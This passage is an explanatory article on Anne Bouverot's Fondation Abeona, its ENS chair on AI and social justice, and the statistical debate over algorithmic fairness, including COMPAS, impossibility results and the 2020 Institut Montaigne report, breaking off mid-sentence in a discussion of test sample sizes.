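# Anne Bouverot, the Fondation Abeona and fairness in AI

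## The Fondation Abeona and its chair at the École normale supérieure

The Fondation Abeona is a small French foundation that funds research and teaching on bias, fairness and social justice in artificial intelligence (AI). Anne Bouverot and Tanya Perelmuter founded it in 2018, the date given in its *First collective Championing Responsible AI*. Its main project is a visiting chair at the École normale supérieure (ENS), a research university in Paris, which has had four holders since 2019. Bouverot later became France's envoy for the AI Action Summit of February 2025 in Paris, where she argued for "inclusive" AI. Judging whether that argument grew out of the foundation's work first requires a look at the work itself.

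Bouverot studied mathematics and computer science at ENS and took a doctorate in AI. She then ran the GSMA, the worldwide association of mobile phone operators, and later the technology company Morpho. Her profile, Fondation Abeona's *Anne Bouverot*, also lists her as chair of the board of ENS, the university that hosts her foundation's chair. In 2020 she was also chairing the board of Technicolor, according to the byline of Bouverot (2020), *How We Are All Concerned by Artificial Intelligence*. Perelmuter has an engineering degree from Columbia University and worked at Riskdata, a financial technology firm, before she headed partnerships at Software Heritage, which archives source code. Institut Montaigne's *Tanya Perelmuter* lists her as Abeona's director of strategy and partnerships.

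The Fondation Abeona is a sheltered foundation (*fondation abritée*), one of the least demanding legal forms a foundation can take in France. Its host is the Fondation de France, which Abeona's *Privacy Policy* names as the legal entity behind it. The founders of a sheltered foundation sign a contract with the host, pick a name and a cause, and choose which projects to support. The host does the bookkeeping and the legal work. Because a sheltered foundation has no legal personality, the host is legally responsible for what it does. According to *Devenez fondateur* (2021), the Fondation de France's brochure for prospective founders, the minimum contribution is €200,000 over five years, compared with €1.5 million in capital for an independent foundation that the state recognizes as being of public utility.

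This arrangement makes the money hard to trace. Each sheltered foundation keeps its own accounts, which an auditor certifies, but the Fondation de France undertakes to publish only combined accounts each year, covering itself and all the foundations it shelters, of which there were 916 in 2020. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 83586*, the deputy Danielle Bousquet wrote to the interior minister that a sheltered foundation has no accounts to publish. Abeona gives no figures for its programmes, and its partners gave none when they announced the chair and the medical research. The €200,000 was the minimum for this type of foundation in 2021 and does not indicate the size of Abeona's budget.

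### How an algorithm picks up past discrimination

The founders funded a study of algorithmic bias at the engineering school Télécom Paris, Bertail, Bounie and colleagues (2019), *Algorithmes*, and explained in a preface to it why they had acted. Their worry came from how machine learning works.

A learning program starts from examples that each pair a description, X, with a label, Y, such as an image and the name of the object in it, or a loan file and whether the borrower repaid. The program searches a large family of possible rules for the one that gets the fewest labels wrong on these examples, and "learning" means only this search. Its makers then apply the rule to new cases whose labels are unknown. Bertail and colleagues explain that the rule will do well on new cases only if the examples are numerous and the new cases come from the same population. The family of rules must also be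 rich enough to fit the data without being too complex.

The procedure does not check whether the labels were just. Suppose a company trains a program on its own hiring records, so that X is an application and Y is whether the recruiters hired the person, and that among equally qualified applicants they hired 60% of the men and 40% of the women. With the information available, the rule that makes the fewest errors on those records accepts all these men and rejects all these women. It disagrees with the recruiters 40% of the time for each sex, but it turns a gap of 20 percentage points in the old decisions into a gap of 100 in the new ones. A program that reported probabilities would only copy the old gap, until somebody set the cut-off at 50%. Bouverot and Perelmuter wrote in the preface that machine learning "learns" such biases and sometimes amplifies them, and this is about the simplest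 way that amplification can happen.

In the same preface, the founders also credit algorithms with making decisions more accurate, and fairer because the same rules apply to everyone. But they were troubled that English-speaking researchers had done most of the work, and on American systems: the Medicare health programme, software that predicts reoffending, and Amazon's recruitment tool. They thought it unlikely that France and Europe therefore faced little risk, or that recommendations drawn from American cases would carry over unchanged.

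That argument rested on a lack of research, which the study could not remedy by itself. Its opening examples of algorithmic discrimination, in court decisions, flat rentals and job advertisements, are American too. The foundation's next project was better aimed. It worked with the Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution, and a chair in AI ethics at Télécom Paris to look for risks of bias in Mon Compte Formation, the French state's search engine for vocational training. Fondation Abeona's *Research on machine learning for neurodegenerative diseases* (the page describes the bias programme, despite its title) places this work between the Télécom Paris study and a 2020 report with the think tank Institut Montaigne, which called for outside audits of high-impact algorithms.

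The foundation's earliest announced project was a two-year partnership with the Paris Brain Institute on two pieces of medical research. The institute made it public on 30 January 2018, when Abeona can have been only weeks old. One piece of research used genomic data and brain images to predict how multiple sclerosis would progress in a given patient. The other developed an algorithm to diagnose diseases such as Alzheimer's from medical images. The link with inequality was the choice of diseases. According to the Paris Brain Institute's *ICM and fondation Abeona partner on two artificial intelligence projects* (2018), women are one and a half times more likely than men to develop Alzheimer's, and three times as many women as men have multiple sclerosis. The founders turned to inequality caused by AI later that year.

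The programme that reached the most people was Objectif IA, a free online course that Institut Montaigne and the online school OpenClassrooms launched with Abeona on 2 April 2020, during the first Covid lockdown. It took under six hours and required no prior knowledge. The partners wanted to train 1% of the French population, more than 650,000 people, within the year, and employers led by the postal group La Poste had already promised 190,000 of their staff, according to Institut Montaigne's *L'IA pour tous, depuis chez soi* (2020). An undated progress report in Académie de Paris' *Former 1% de la population française aux enjeux de l'intelligence artificielle* says that 110,000 people had started the course and 67,000 had finished it. That is a high completion rate for a free course, but 67,000 was only about a tenth of the target at that point. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR offered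 a version adapted for Canada in French and English (*Entrez dans le monde de l'intelligence artificielle*). A five-hour successor, Destination AI, has since replaced Objectif IA among the Fondation Abeona's projects.

### The chair

ENS opened the chair on 18 September 2019 with an evening lecture by its first holder. The agreement was for three years and renewable. Each year the chair was to bring an outside expert to ENS and hold seminars for researchers, students and the public. Its subject, in ENS's English wording, was "justice, bias and equity in artificial intelligence". (The French version uses *équité*, which researchers writing in English usually call fairness.) Gabriel Peyré, a mathematician at the national research organisation CNRS, was its scientific director, and ENS housed it in its new data science centre. Thierry Poibeau, a CNRS research director who works on language and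 computing, now leads it with Perelmuter, according to the ENS Foundation's *Social Justice and Artificial Intelligence Chair*, so the donor helps run the chair it funds.

The first holder, Kate Crawford, had co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University and was a researcher at Microsoft. Her earlier work had drawn attention to biased and discriminatory decisions by AI systems, which matched the chair's remit. But by the time she came to Paris she was writing *Atlas of AI*, which places AI in the context of history, politics, labour and the environment. Labour and the environment fall outside a technical test of bias, such as whether an algorithm treats two applicants alike, so the chair's first appointment already went beyond bias in that sense. According to TU Wien's biography, *Kate Crawford*, she also co-led an international working group on the foundations of machine learning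 at ENS.

In 2019 the chair was called "AI and Justice". By 9 September 2020, when the partners announced its second holder in ENS's *Karine Gentelet, nouvelle titulaire de la Chaire Abeona* (2020), it had become a chair in AI and social justice. It had also gained a third partner, OBVIA, a Quebec network of more than 220 researchers on the social effects of AI, initially led by Université Laval in Quebec City. The three-year agreement, signed in the presence of a minister from each side, placed the chair's work "under the prism of equity, diversity and inclusion". By 2025 Université Laval was also a named partner.

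Karine Gentelet is a sociologist at the Université du Québec en Outaouais who works on the rights of Indigenous peoples. Her project starts from inequalities of power between groups, which she attributes to dominant social structures or colonisation and which existed before AI. Researchers have studied how AI affects people, but rarely how those people might take part in governing it. They want to be "not only consulted, but included", she wrote, because those who build and deploy these systems lack the knowledge that comes from living with the consequences.

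Her project title refers to reversing "invisibility in algorithms". According to Gentelet and Lambert (2021), *Social Justice*, groups stay invisible to digital technology either because they are already on the margins of society or because nobody treats their needs as a priority. This invisibility also limits audits, because an auditor can compare error rates between groups only if the records include those groups, and there are no errors to count for people the records leave out.

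Gentelet argued for what she calls citizen governance on democratic grounds, that people should have a say over systems that affect them, and on practical grounds, that participation is fundamental to limiting bias from design through to use. The second reason, unlike the first, is a factual claim that could turn out to be false. The chair's research partly addressed it. Her team studied how regulation and consultation might give affected people a formal role, and collected cases from around the world in which communities and civil society groups had set up AI projects for their own ends. It also wrote about the digital data strategies of First Peoples. Such cases can show that communities build and run their own tools, but showing that participation reduces bias would require comparing systems made with and without it. Obvia's *Social Justice and Artificial Intelligence Chair 2020-2022*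 lists no such comparison among the publications.

Gentelet stayed two years, and a conference at ENS on 31 May 2022 presented her work. Bouverot's involvement with the chair went beyond funding it. The conference's preliminary programme, published in Obvia's *Rethinking Social Justice in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, listed her as giving opening remarks and moderating a panel on regulation and human rights, with speakers from the French rights ombudsman, the Council of Europe and the Canadian foreign ministry.

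Anne-Sophie Hulin, a professor of law at the Université de Sherbrooke in Quebec, held the chair between Gentelet and its present holder, and turned its focus to data. Her closing conference, at ENS on 8 February 2024, dealt with the "general interest" (*intérêt général*), the French idea of a public good that can justify state action. In *Between Data Governance and Artificial Intelligence*, Hulin, Burgun and colleagues ask how far pursuing the general interest can legitimise digital innovation, and how it should shape the rules. A government can invoke the general interest to open up people's data as readily as to protect it.

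Sasha Luccioni, whose appointment the partners announced on 28 January 2025, moved the chair further from the subject of bias than any previous holder. She leads work on AI and climate at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, and her project is to develop tools and standards for measuring AI's environmental impact. Part of the difficulty is that companies, according to Obvia's *Developing Standards for Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, have been releasing less data on the subject while their energy use climbs. The same project description puts data centres at 2% of the world's electricity use and 4% of its greenhouse gas emissions. These figures are hard to reconcile, because electricity is only one of several sources of emissions. The share due to AI is unknown in any case, a gap the project is meant to address.

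In Obvia's *Dr. Sasha Luccioni appointed Chair, Social Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Bouverot and Perelmuter gave a reason for a chair in social justice to fund carbon accounting: open methods of assessment would help to ensure that AI's "benefits and costs are distributed more equitably". Luccioni drew the connection more widely in her first lecture at ENS, asking who gets left out when an innovation benefits only a minority, and what knowledge disappears when digital tools replace dictionaries and maps. "AI doesn't need more energy", she said, "it needs less concentration of power" (ENS Foundation, *Exploring Ethics and AI*). The ENS Foundation lists her as the chair's holder for 2025–2026 and names no successor. It also lists a workshop on AI's environmental impacts on 9 June 2026.

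### Where fairness stops and social justice goes on

In the sense used by Bertail and colleagues, an algorithm is fair if its results do not disadvantage people because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or origin on which the law forbids unequal treatment. The holders of the chair have used "social justice" to also cover who has power over a system, who takes part in decisions about it and who bears its burdens. A system can therefore do well on fairness but badly on social justice.

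In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency uses an algorithm to select claimants for fraud checks. It wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 honest claimants born in the country and 100 of 2,000 honest claimants born abroad. The false positive rate, the share of honest people whom the algorithm flags, is 5% in both groups, so the system passes one common statistical test of fairness. The agency also suspends payments during each check, which takes two months. No claimant helped design the system or can find out why it selected them. The state does not use a comparable system to check the tax returns of the wealthy.

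Six hundred honest people are now short of rent money, and equal rates do not fix that. The test compares claimants only with other claimants, so it misses that the state watches only claimants, and that the agency saves money on the system while the people it wrongly flags bear the cost of its mistakes. Retraining the model would not help either. It would help to keep paying people during checks, include claimants in setting the agency's rules, or drop the system.

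The wider idea has its own weakness, since it sets no threshold to meet. An engineer can compute a false positive rate and a regulator can set a limit on it, but there is no comparable measure of whether claimants have enough say. An agency could hold one public meeting and call it participation. Gentelet's distinction between consulting people and including them is a good reply to that agency, but it can't be measured precisely. The book that came out of her chair, *Les intelligences artificielles au prisme de la justice sociale* (UBC Press), adds solidarity and dignity to justice and equity, which makes the idea richer but even harder to audit. The foundation funded both kinds of work, mostly in different places, with the measurable kind at Télécom Paris and the wider kind at ENS.

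### The AI and Society Institute

On 5 December 2023, Abeona, ENS and Université Paris Dauphine announced a larger body, the AI and Society Institute. The first of its research areas was "AI and social justice", followed by the future of work, the robustness and security of AI systems, and disinformation in the age of generative AI. The institute was to do research, train people, inform the public and influence policy, with public and private funding. Bouverot said in the announcement by Fondation Abeona (2023) that other countries already had independent institutes of this kind and that France needed one.

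She co-chaired the steering committee with the physicist Marc Mézard, a former director of ENS. Its members included the AI researcher Yann LeCun; Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society; the technology investor Xavier Lazarus; and Martin Tisné, who directed a philanthropic programme on AI at the Omidyar Group. Perelmuter and Peyré were also members, which tied the institute closely to the chair.

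Much of the institute's early activity concerned the Paris summit. It ran the official consultation of civil society and experts in October 2024, and a citizens' convention on AI in February 2025 with Missions Publiques, an organisation that stages public deliberation. It has since published briefs on productivity, energy efficiency rules and Europe's dependence on foreign technology, all listed in the AI & Society Institute's *News and events*. In December 2025 the institute, ENS and the consultancy Capgemini opened an observatory of AI's environmental impact, a theme Luccioni had brought to the chair.

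The AI & Society Institute now lists its co-founders as ENS, Dauphine, their parent university PSL and an association set up for the purpose, without Abeona. The three headings of its 2025–2026 programme are governance and democracy, health and sustainability, and economic and social development. Social justice is no longer a heading. Bouverot still sits on the steering committee, as chair of the ENS board. The institute's *Community* page lists Perelmuter among the experts thanked for helping with the launch.

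## Why there is no single definition of a fair algorithm

The study of algorithmic bias that the Fondation Abeona financed came out in February 2019, seven months before the chair opened at ENS. Bertail and colleagues, who work in economics, statistics and machine learning, reviewed existing research but ran no experiments and tested no French system. Most of their account of where bias comes from is still sound, but their account of what fairness means is weaker and gives only one side of the field's best-known dispute.

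Bertail and colleagues separate three qualities that people expect of an algorithm. A neutral algorithm gives a faithful picture of reality, though this idea is hard to apply to a program meant to rank some things above others. A loyal algorithm gives its users the results they expect and serves the interests of the people it is meant for. Fairness, as before, concerns protected attributes. A loyal algorithm can be unfair. For example, a rental site that ranks tenants exactly as landlords would like is loyal to the landlords, but if they dislike foreign names, it is unfair to tenants who have them. Bertail and colleagues use "bias" for a departure from any of the three qualities.

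The word "bias" covers very different failures. Statisticians have traditionally used it to mean a systematic gap between a measurement and the truth. But accurate records of an unequal society are unequal too, and a program that reproduces them faithfully has no such error to correct. In *L'équité dans la machine*, Benbouzid (2022) concludes that bias in such cases is a matter of social norms, which more rigorous methods cannot settle, and that nobody can build a neutral decision system.

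### Where bias comes from

Bertail and colleagues sort the sources of bias into cognitive, statistical and economic. Cognitive bias comes from how people think. Programmers may pick variables that confirm what they already believe, and stereotypes get into the text from which programs learn. The study's example is word embedding, a technique for working out how words relate from how often they occur together. In research from 2016, a program using this technique linked "woman" to housekeeper, nanny and receptionist, and "man" to philosopher, captain and financier. The pairings came from ordinary writing on the internet and no programmer chose them, so the example could equally be classed as bad data.

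Amazon's recruiting tool is the main statistical case. From 2015 the company used a program, trained on ten years of CVs, to rate applicants from one to five stars. The managers Amazon had hired were overwhelmingly men. The program marked down graduates of women-only colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favoured words such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common in men's CVs. Deleting the applicant's sex from the file would not have stopped this, because the other words revealed it.

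Errors in credit scores are harder to see because a bank can learn who repays only from people it has lent to. Its records leave out everyone it refused and everyone who borrowed elsewhere. If it turned down good borrowers in the past, it cannot find the mistake in its own data. Saporta (2022) points out in *Fairness, explainability, paradoxes and bias* that nobody will ever know whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

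Economic incentives can make an algorithm's results unequal even without prejudice or bad data. Advertisers pay more to reach young women online than young men, so an algorithm that placed adverts for science and engineering jobs as cheaply as possible showed them to fewer women. Better data would not have changed this. The advertiser would have had to pay more or give the algorithm a different goal.

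The study's main statistical remedy corrects for people missing from the data. The analyst estimates each person's probability of appearing in the records and weights that person by one divided by that probability. Suppose a bank's records include 500 of the 1,000 would-be borrowers in one district and 100 of the 1,000 in another. Each recorded borrower counts as two people in the first district and ten in the second, so each district counts as 1,000 people when the program learns.

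This works if the people in the records resemble the people who are missing. If the bank lent only to the hundred safest applicants in the second district, each of them stands in for nine riskier neighbours, and the program will underestimate the risk there. Weighting also cannot account for applicants whom the bank would never have accepted, because their probability of appearing in the records is zero. Bertail and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities are often unknown, in which case the analyst needs outside information such as a separate survey. Saporta adds that attempts to fill in the missing data on refused loans have not always been conclusive.

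Reweighting also leaves past decisions unchanged, so it would not make an old hiring record fairer. Resampling, a simpler method that copies or deletes records until the proportions look right, can even hide the unfairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a test on hiring data in which resampling seemed to equalize the groups on the usual measures, while data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%.

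### Three definitions and the COMPAS dispute

Bertail and colleagues took their formal definitions of fairness from *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018). Anti-classification, also known as fairness through ignorance, requires that two people who differ only in protected attributes get the same decision. Calibration requires that a score mean the same thing in every group. For example, loan applicants with an estimated 10% risk of default should default at the same rate in every group. Classification parity requires that some measure of the algorithm's performance be equal across groups.

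Bertail and colleagues treat classification parity as another name for demographic parity, which means that the same share of each group gets a given decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel define it more broadly, as a family of criteria covering any measure computed from a table of decisions against outcomes. That family includes both demographic parity and equality of false positive rates. The difference matters here because the field's most famous dispute is about false positives.

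An algorithm can meet one of these definitions and still treat people badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income. The scores may be perfectly calibrated, but the bank will still refuse creditworthy people from minorities who live in poorer areas. Ignoring a protected attribute can also do harm. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven on a risk scale that did not account for sex reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who relied on the scale would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

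That scale was COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It turns the answers to more than 100 questions into a score from 1 to 10 and does not use race. Journalists at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica obtained the county's scores and checked whether the defendants were arrested again within two years, counting any score above 4 as a prediction that they would be. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the program rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend as risky. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low-risk.

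Bertail and colleagues repeat these figures and conclude that COMPAS overestimates the risk of Black defendants and underestimates that of white ones. But they misread ProPublica's tables when they report that COMPAS predicts correctly in 61% of cases, 59% for Black defendants and 63% for white. The 61% is the share of people rated risky who reoffended. Overall accuracy was 65%, or 4,716 correct predictions out of 7,214. The group figures are also reversed, since 63% of the Black defendants rated risky reoffended and 59% of the white ones did.

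The slip matters because these numbers are evidence for Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe objected that the journalists had ignored the different rates at which Black and white defendants reoffend. It maintained that its scores were equally accurate for both groups, in the sense that a risky rating meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending whoever received it. This property is called predictive parity. Bertail and colleagues leave this reply out, although it had been public for about two years.

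### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that four quantities are tied together in any algorithm that sorts people into risky and not risky:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the algorithm misses, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

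The formula follows from the definitions of these rates. Correct flags make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the group. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

An algorithm could have the same positive predictive value (60%) and the same false negative rate (40%) for two groups of 1,000 people, even if one group has 500 reoffenders and the other has 300.

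| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flags that are correct (PPV) | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders missed (FNR) | 40% | 40% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged (FPR) | 40% | 17% |

People in group A who would not have reoffended are more than twice as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group B, though a flag is equally reliable in both groups. Equalising the false positive rates would worsen another measure. The algorithm could raise group B's rate to 40% by flagging 280 of its 700 non-reoffenders, but then only 39% of the flags in that group would be correct. Or it could lower group A's rate to 17% and keep 60% of its flags correct, but it would then miss about 74% of the group's reoffenders.

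COMPAS fits this pattern. The base rates in ProPublica's data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. In the formula, that difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders (72%, against 52% of white reoffenders). ProPublica's claim about the errors and Northpointe's claim about what a rating meant were both correct, but no imperfect algorithm could have met both standards of fairness with base rates this far apart.

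Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They required scores to be calibrated in each group and average scores to be equal across groups, both among people who reoffend and among people who do not. These conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even approximate fairness requires data that come close to one of those two cases. The result applies however the scores are produced, including to a judge's own estimates.

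Somebody therefore has to choose a definition, and Saporta calls this an ethical choice, not a statistical one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) links the choice to the decision the algorithm informs. In detention decisions, a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended, which is a reason to equalise false positive rates. For a screening test that only leads to a further check, missed cases may matter more.

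Corbett-Davies and Goel think this choice is badly framed. They argue that if the distribution of risk really differs between two groups, error rates will differ even when every individual estimate is correct, and that forcing the error rates to match means treating some low-risk people as high-risk. They would usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes if necessary, and apply the same threshold to everyone.

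This is persuasive as long as the data measure the right thing. COMPAS predicts arrests, and Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves note that American police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, such as drug use. Part of the gap in base rates that Northpointe cited may therefore reflect differences in policing rather than in offending, and it is impossible to separate the two using arrest data alone. Separately, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a mistake in assembling its data that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the predictive values but hardly affects the error rates on which ProPublica based its charge.

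Base rates can also respond to the algorithm. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) model people whose decision to comply with a rule depends partly on what will happen if the algorithm flags them. An institution first adds randomness to its decisions until the error rates match across groups. It then adjusts the penalties or rewards until both groups comply equally often. Equal error rates and predictive parity can then hold together because the base rates are equal. However, members of different groups may face different penalties for the same classification. Fines scaled to income are familiar, but fines scaled to ethnic origin would be very hard to defend.

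### Individual against group fairness

Bertail and colleagues make the broader claim that formal definitions of fairness are incompatible with one another. Their simplest example is the conflict between individual and group fairness. In college admissions, they write, group fairness would require equal admission rates for men and women, while individual fairness would require the college to assess each person without regard to sex.

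The theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues do not show that individual and group fairness are incompatible, because they compare one group statistic with another, and only where base rates differ. The college admissions example does not prove it either. If men and women apply with the same spread of qualifications, a college that ignores sex will admit them at about the same rate and meet both requirements. Ignoring sex is also anti-classification rather than individual fairness, which requires only that similar people receive similar results and does not specify who counts as similar.

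In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) uses college admissions to argue that the conflict comes mostly from unstated assumptions. Suppose an admissions panel concludes that applicants from group A face obstacles that lower their scores on the SAT, an American entrance exam, by an average of 100 points. The panel could equalise admission rates, or it could count a 1500 from group A as similar to a 1600 from group B and treat similar applicants alike. The same belief about obstacles justifies both the group measure and the individual one. A panel that attributed the gap to the applicants' own choices would have little reason to equalise admission rates.

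On this view, the two kinds of fairness conflict when a college ignores the obstacles in measuring how similar applicants are but accounts for them in setting admission rates. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), which Bertail and colleagues cite in support of incompatibility, is consistent with this view. It argues that measures of fairness rest on unstated assumptions about society, and that the conflict is often between those assumptions.

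Binns's argument removes the conflict of principle, but people will still disagree about the facts of disadvantage, where evidence can help more than it can with the choice of measure. An applicant from group B who scored 1550 and lost a place to someone from group A with 1500 can say that a 100-point adjustment is too large, or that the other applicant had an expensive tutor and faced none of the obstacles it is meant to offset. Binns accepts that a panel cannot know the exact size of the effect and that others may rightly challenge its assumptions.

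### Newer results and language models

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of criteria, however long, can certify an algorithm as fair. Most criteria compare an average across two groups, such as the share of people accepted. If the groups' data differ at all, the groups can match on every listed average and still differ on another. For example, a lender might approve men and women at equal rates while approving far fewer women over 60 than men over 60. This result holds even when base rates are equal, unlike the results of 2016 and 2017.

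The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because it counts any measurable difference between the groups as a violation of some possible criterion, including differences that nobody would call unjust. A regulator can still check the criteria that matter for a given decision. Smola and Smola also show that approximate fairness is possible, but that it reduces predictive power more when base rates are further apart. Demographic parity is popular in legal frameworks because it can be computed without knowing the true outcomes. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) advises organisations to check whether base rates differ before imposing it, because if they do, equal acceptance rates may conflict with equal error rates.

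All these definitions suit an algorithm that makes a yes-or-no decision. Language models mostly produce text, and there may be no later outcome to check it against. One common test changes a person's group in a question and compares the answers. But different answers may both be appropriate, and answers that look alike can still contain subtle bias, as *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges about its own method. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 400 pairs of prompts across five models and found systematic disparities in how the models justified decisions about different groups, though it used only automated measures that human readers had not yet validated.

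Chance is a further difficulty, since a model may score the same file differently on two runs. Even if the model treats six groups alike, the gap between the highest and lowest group will normally be about 2.25 times the gap between two runs. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests models as they carry out tasks such as hiring, corrects for this. It still found a consistent ordering of the groups in four of its hiring tests, with 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 between the top and the bottom. That difference is small for any one applicant, but it could lead to a visible gap in who gets interviewed when an employer selects only the best few of several hundred. The test was too small to detect moderate effects reliably.

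A good result can be just as hard to interpret. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on ambiguous questions that invite a stereotype, and the models mostly declined to pick an answer. One measure of disparity between subgroups was close to zero, largely because there were so few answers to compare. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) proposes evaluating how models behave in use instead, including how firmly they keep to a position and how receptive they are to their peers. Researchers have not agreed on how large a disparity must be before a model counts as unfair.

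## Testing algorithms for discrimination: the 2020 Institut Montaigne report

In March 2020, Institut Montaigne's *Algorithms* made eight proposals for what French companies and public bodies should do until researchers agree on what fairness means. The report continued the study that the Fondation Abeona had financed a year earlier, and two of that study's four authors sat on the report's task force.

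Bouverot chaired the task force with Thierry Delaporte, then chief operating officer of the consultancy Capgemini. Perelmuter was general rapporteur, and *Algorithmes : contrôle des biais S.V.P* (2020), the summary on the think tank's website, lists her as its only author. The task force interviewed about forty people, including the head of the CNIL, the French data protection authority. Nine of its fourteen ordinary members came from companies, among them Airbus, AXA, IBM, Microsoft and Uber.

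The French edition of the report, *Algorithmes : contrôle des biais S.V.P* (2020), describes Institut Montaigne's funding as exclusively private, but the list of supporters in the English edition includes the Caisse des Dépôts, a public institution, alongside Google, Microsoft, Uber and Capgemini. The think tank advised against a general law on algorithmic bias, which some of its supporters would have had to comply with. This is a reason to look closely at the arguments for the advice, though it does not make the advice wrong.

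According to a notice at the end, the report's views are those of Institut Montaigne and not necessarily those of the people it names, so it is not safe to quote the report as Bouverot's own opinion. But she and Delaporte signed the article that launched the task force in July 2019, *Algorithms, Data and Bias*. They started from the prejudices that guide human decisions and asked why algorithms should be any different. In a joint statement for the press release (Institut Montaigne, 2020), the two chairs also called the subject a major one. Bouverot alone signed the article on AI that she published in September 2020.

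### The case for active fairness

France has long tried to prevent discrimination by keeping protected attributes out of decisions. Institut Montaigne argued that this does not work for algorithms, because they can often infer those attributes from other data. If a car insurer deletes sex from its files but charges more for red cars, which men own more often, its premiums will still depend partly on sex.

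In the report's argument, an organisation also has to measure discrimination in order to find it. If the insurer does not record its customers' sex, it cannot compare what men and women pay. Deleting the attribute then hides unequal treatment without preventing it.

The report therefore recommended "active fairness", which means collecting protected attributes solely to test whether results depend on them. The company would first send an impact assessment to the CNIL. It would then collect the data, with consent, from either a fraction of its users (20%, for example) or a few thousand people. Job applicants might not believe a recruiter who promised to use their answers only for testing, so an outside body could collect the data instead.

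The first two steps are convincing, and Amazon's recruiting tool illustrates both well. The restriction to testing is harder to defend, because some errors are easiest to correct by using the protected attribute. Under active fairness, Broward County could discover that its risk scale was too harsh on women, but could not add sex to the scale to correct it. The rapporteurs cite Corbett-Davies and Goel in support of their approach, though both would allow protected attributes in the estimate itself.

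Collecting data on ethnic origin also raises a constitutional problem in France, where the state recognises citizens and not ethnic communities. In 2007 the Constitutional Council struck down a provision that would have authorised such collection, citing Article 1 of the Constitution, which guarantees equality before the law "without distinction of origin, race or religion". The Council still allowed studies to use objective facts such as name, nationality and place of birth, or people's own sense of belonging.

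Institut Montaigne replied that refusing to measure discrimination helps it continue. The report quotes the sociologist François Héran, who defended a large survey on origins against the suspicion that its questions threatened the Republic, when they were meant to help explain discrimination. It also ruled out quotas for the 25 protected attributes. It proposed extending the legal exceptions that already let statisticians collect some sensitive data. But those exceptions leave out ethnic origin, as the report notes, and an ordinary law cannot overrule the Constitutional Council. A French company would probably have to rely on names and places of birth, and a place of birth does not show that a woman born in Lyon is Black.

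### Testing on the model of drug trials

Institut Montaigne wanted organisations to test an algorithm before using it, much as a drug company tests a medicine on a sample of patients to check that it works and does no harm. The Villani report, which set out France's AI strategy in 2018, had instead called for AI whose decisions people could explain. Institut Montaigne's rapporteurs doubted that this was always possible, or that it would help much. An algorithm with 50,000 rules would remain incomprehensible even if every rule could be explained, and publishing the rules might give away trade secrets. The rapporteurs compared users to airline passengers, who want to know that the plane has passed its safety tests rather than how it flies.

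A better argument for testing is that discrimination usually shows up only when many cases are compared. A rejected applicant can receive a full and accurate explanation and still not know whether the algorithm rejects women more often than men. However, she may need that explanation to contest her own case, and the report also called for people to be able to appeal.

The comparison with medicine is incomplete, because a drug company has to convince a public agency before it can sell a medicine. Under the report's proposal, the organisation would run the tests itself and decide what counts as fair, perhaps with advice from the CNIL. Some companies already accepted false positive rates that differed by up to 5%, and some recruiters wanted at least 40% women. The proposal's English heading is "Require testing algorithms before use", but the French one has only "Tester" (test), and the report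 proposed no general law to enforce testing.

In one of the report's examples, a temping agency finds that its algorithm recommends too few women for a job. The agency could aim for the share of women it has placed in such jobs before, the share in the whole profession, or a figure of its own choosing, such as half. The rapporteurs thought any of these might be fair, though an algorithm could meet the first target and miss the third.

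The limit on sample size protects privacy, but it also restricts what a test can find. Suppose an algorithm's false positive rate is 20% in one group and 25% in another. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap and accepts the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. With two groups of equal size, the number of people it needs in each is roughly

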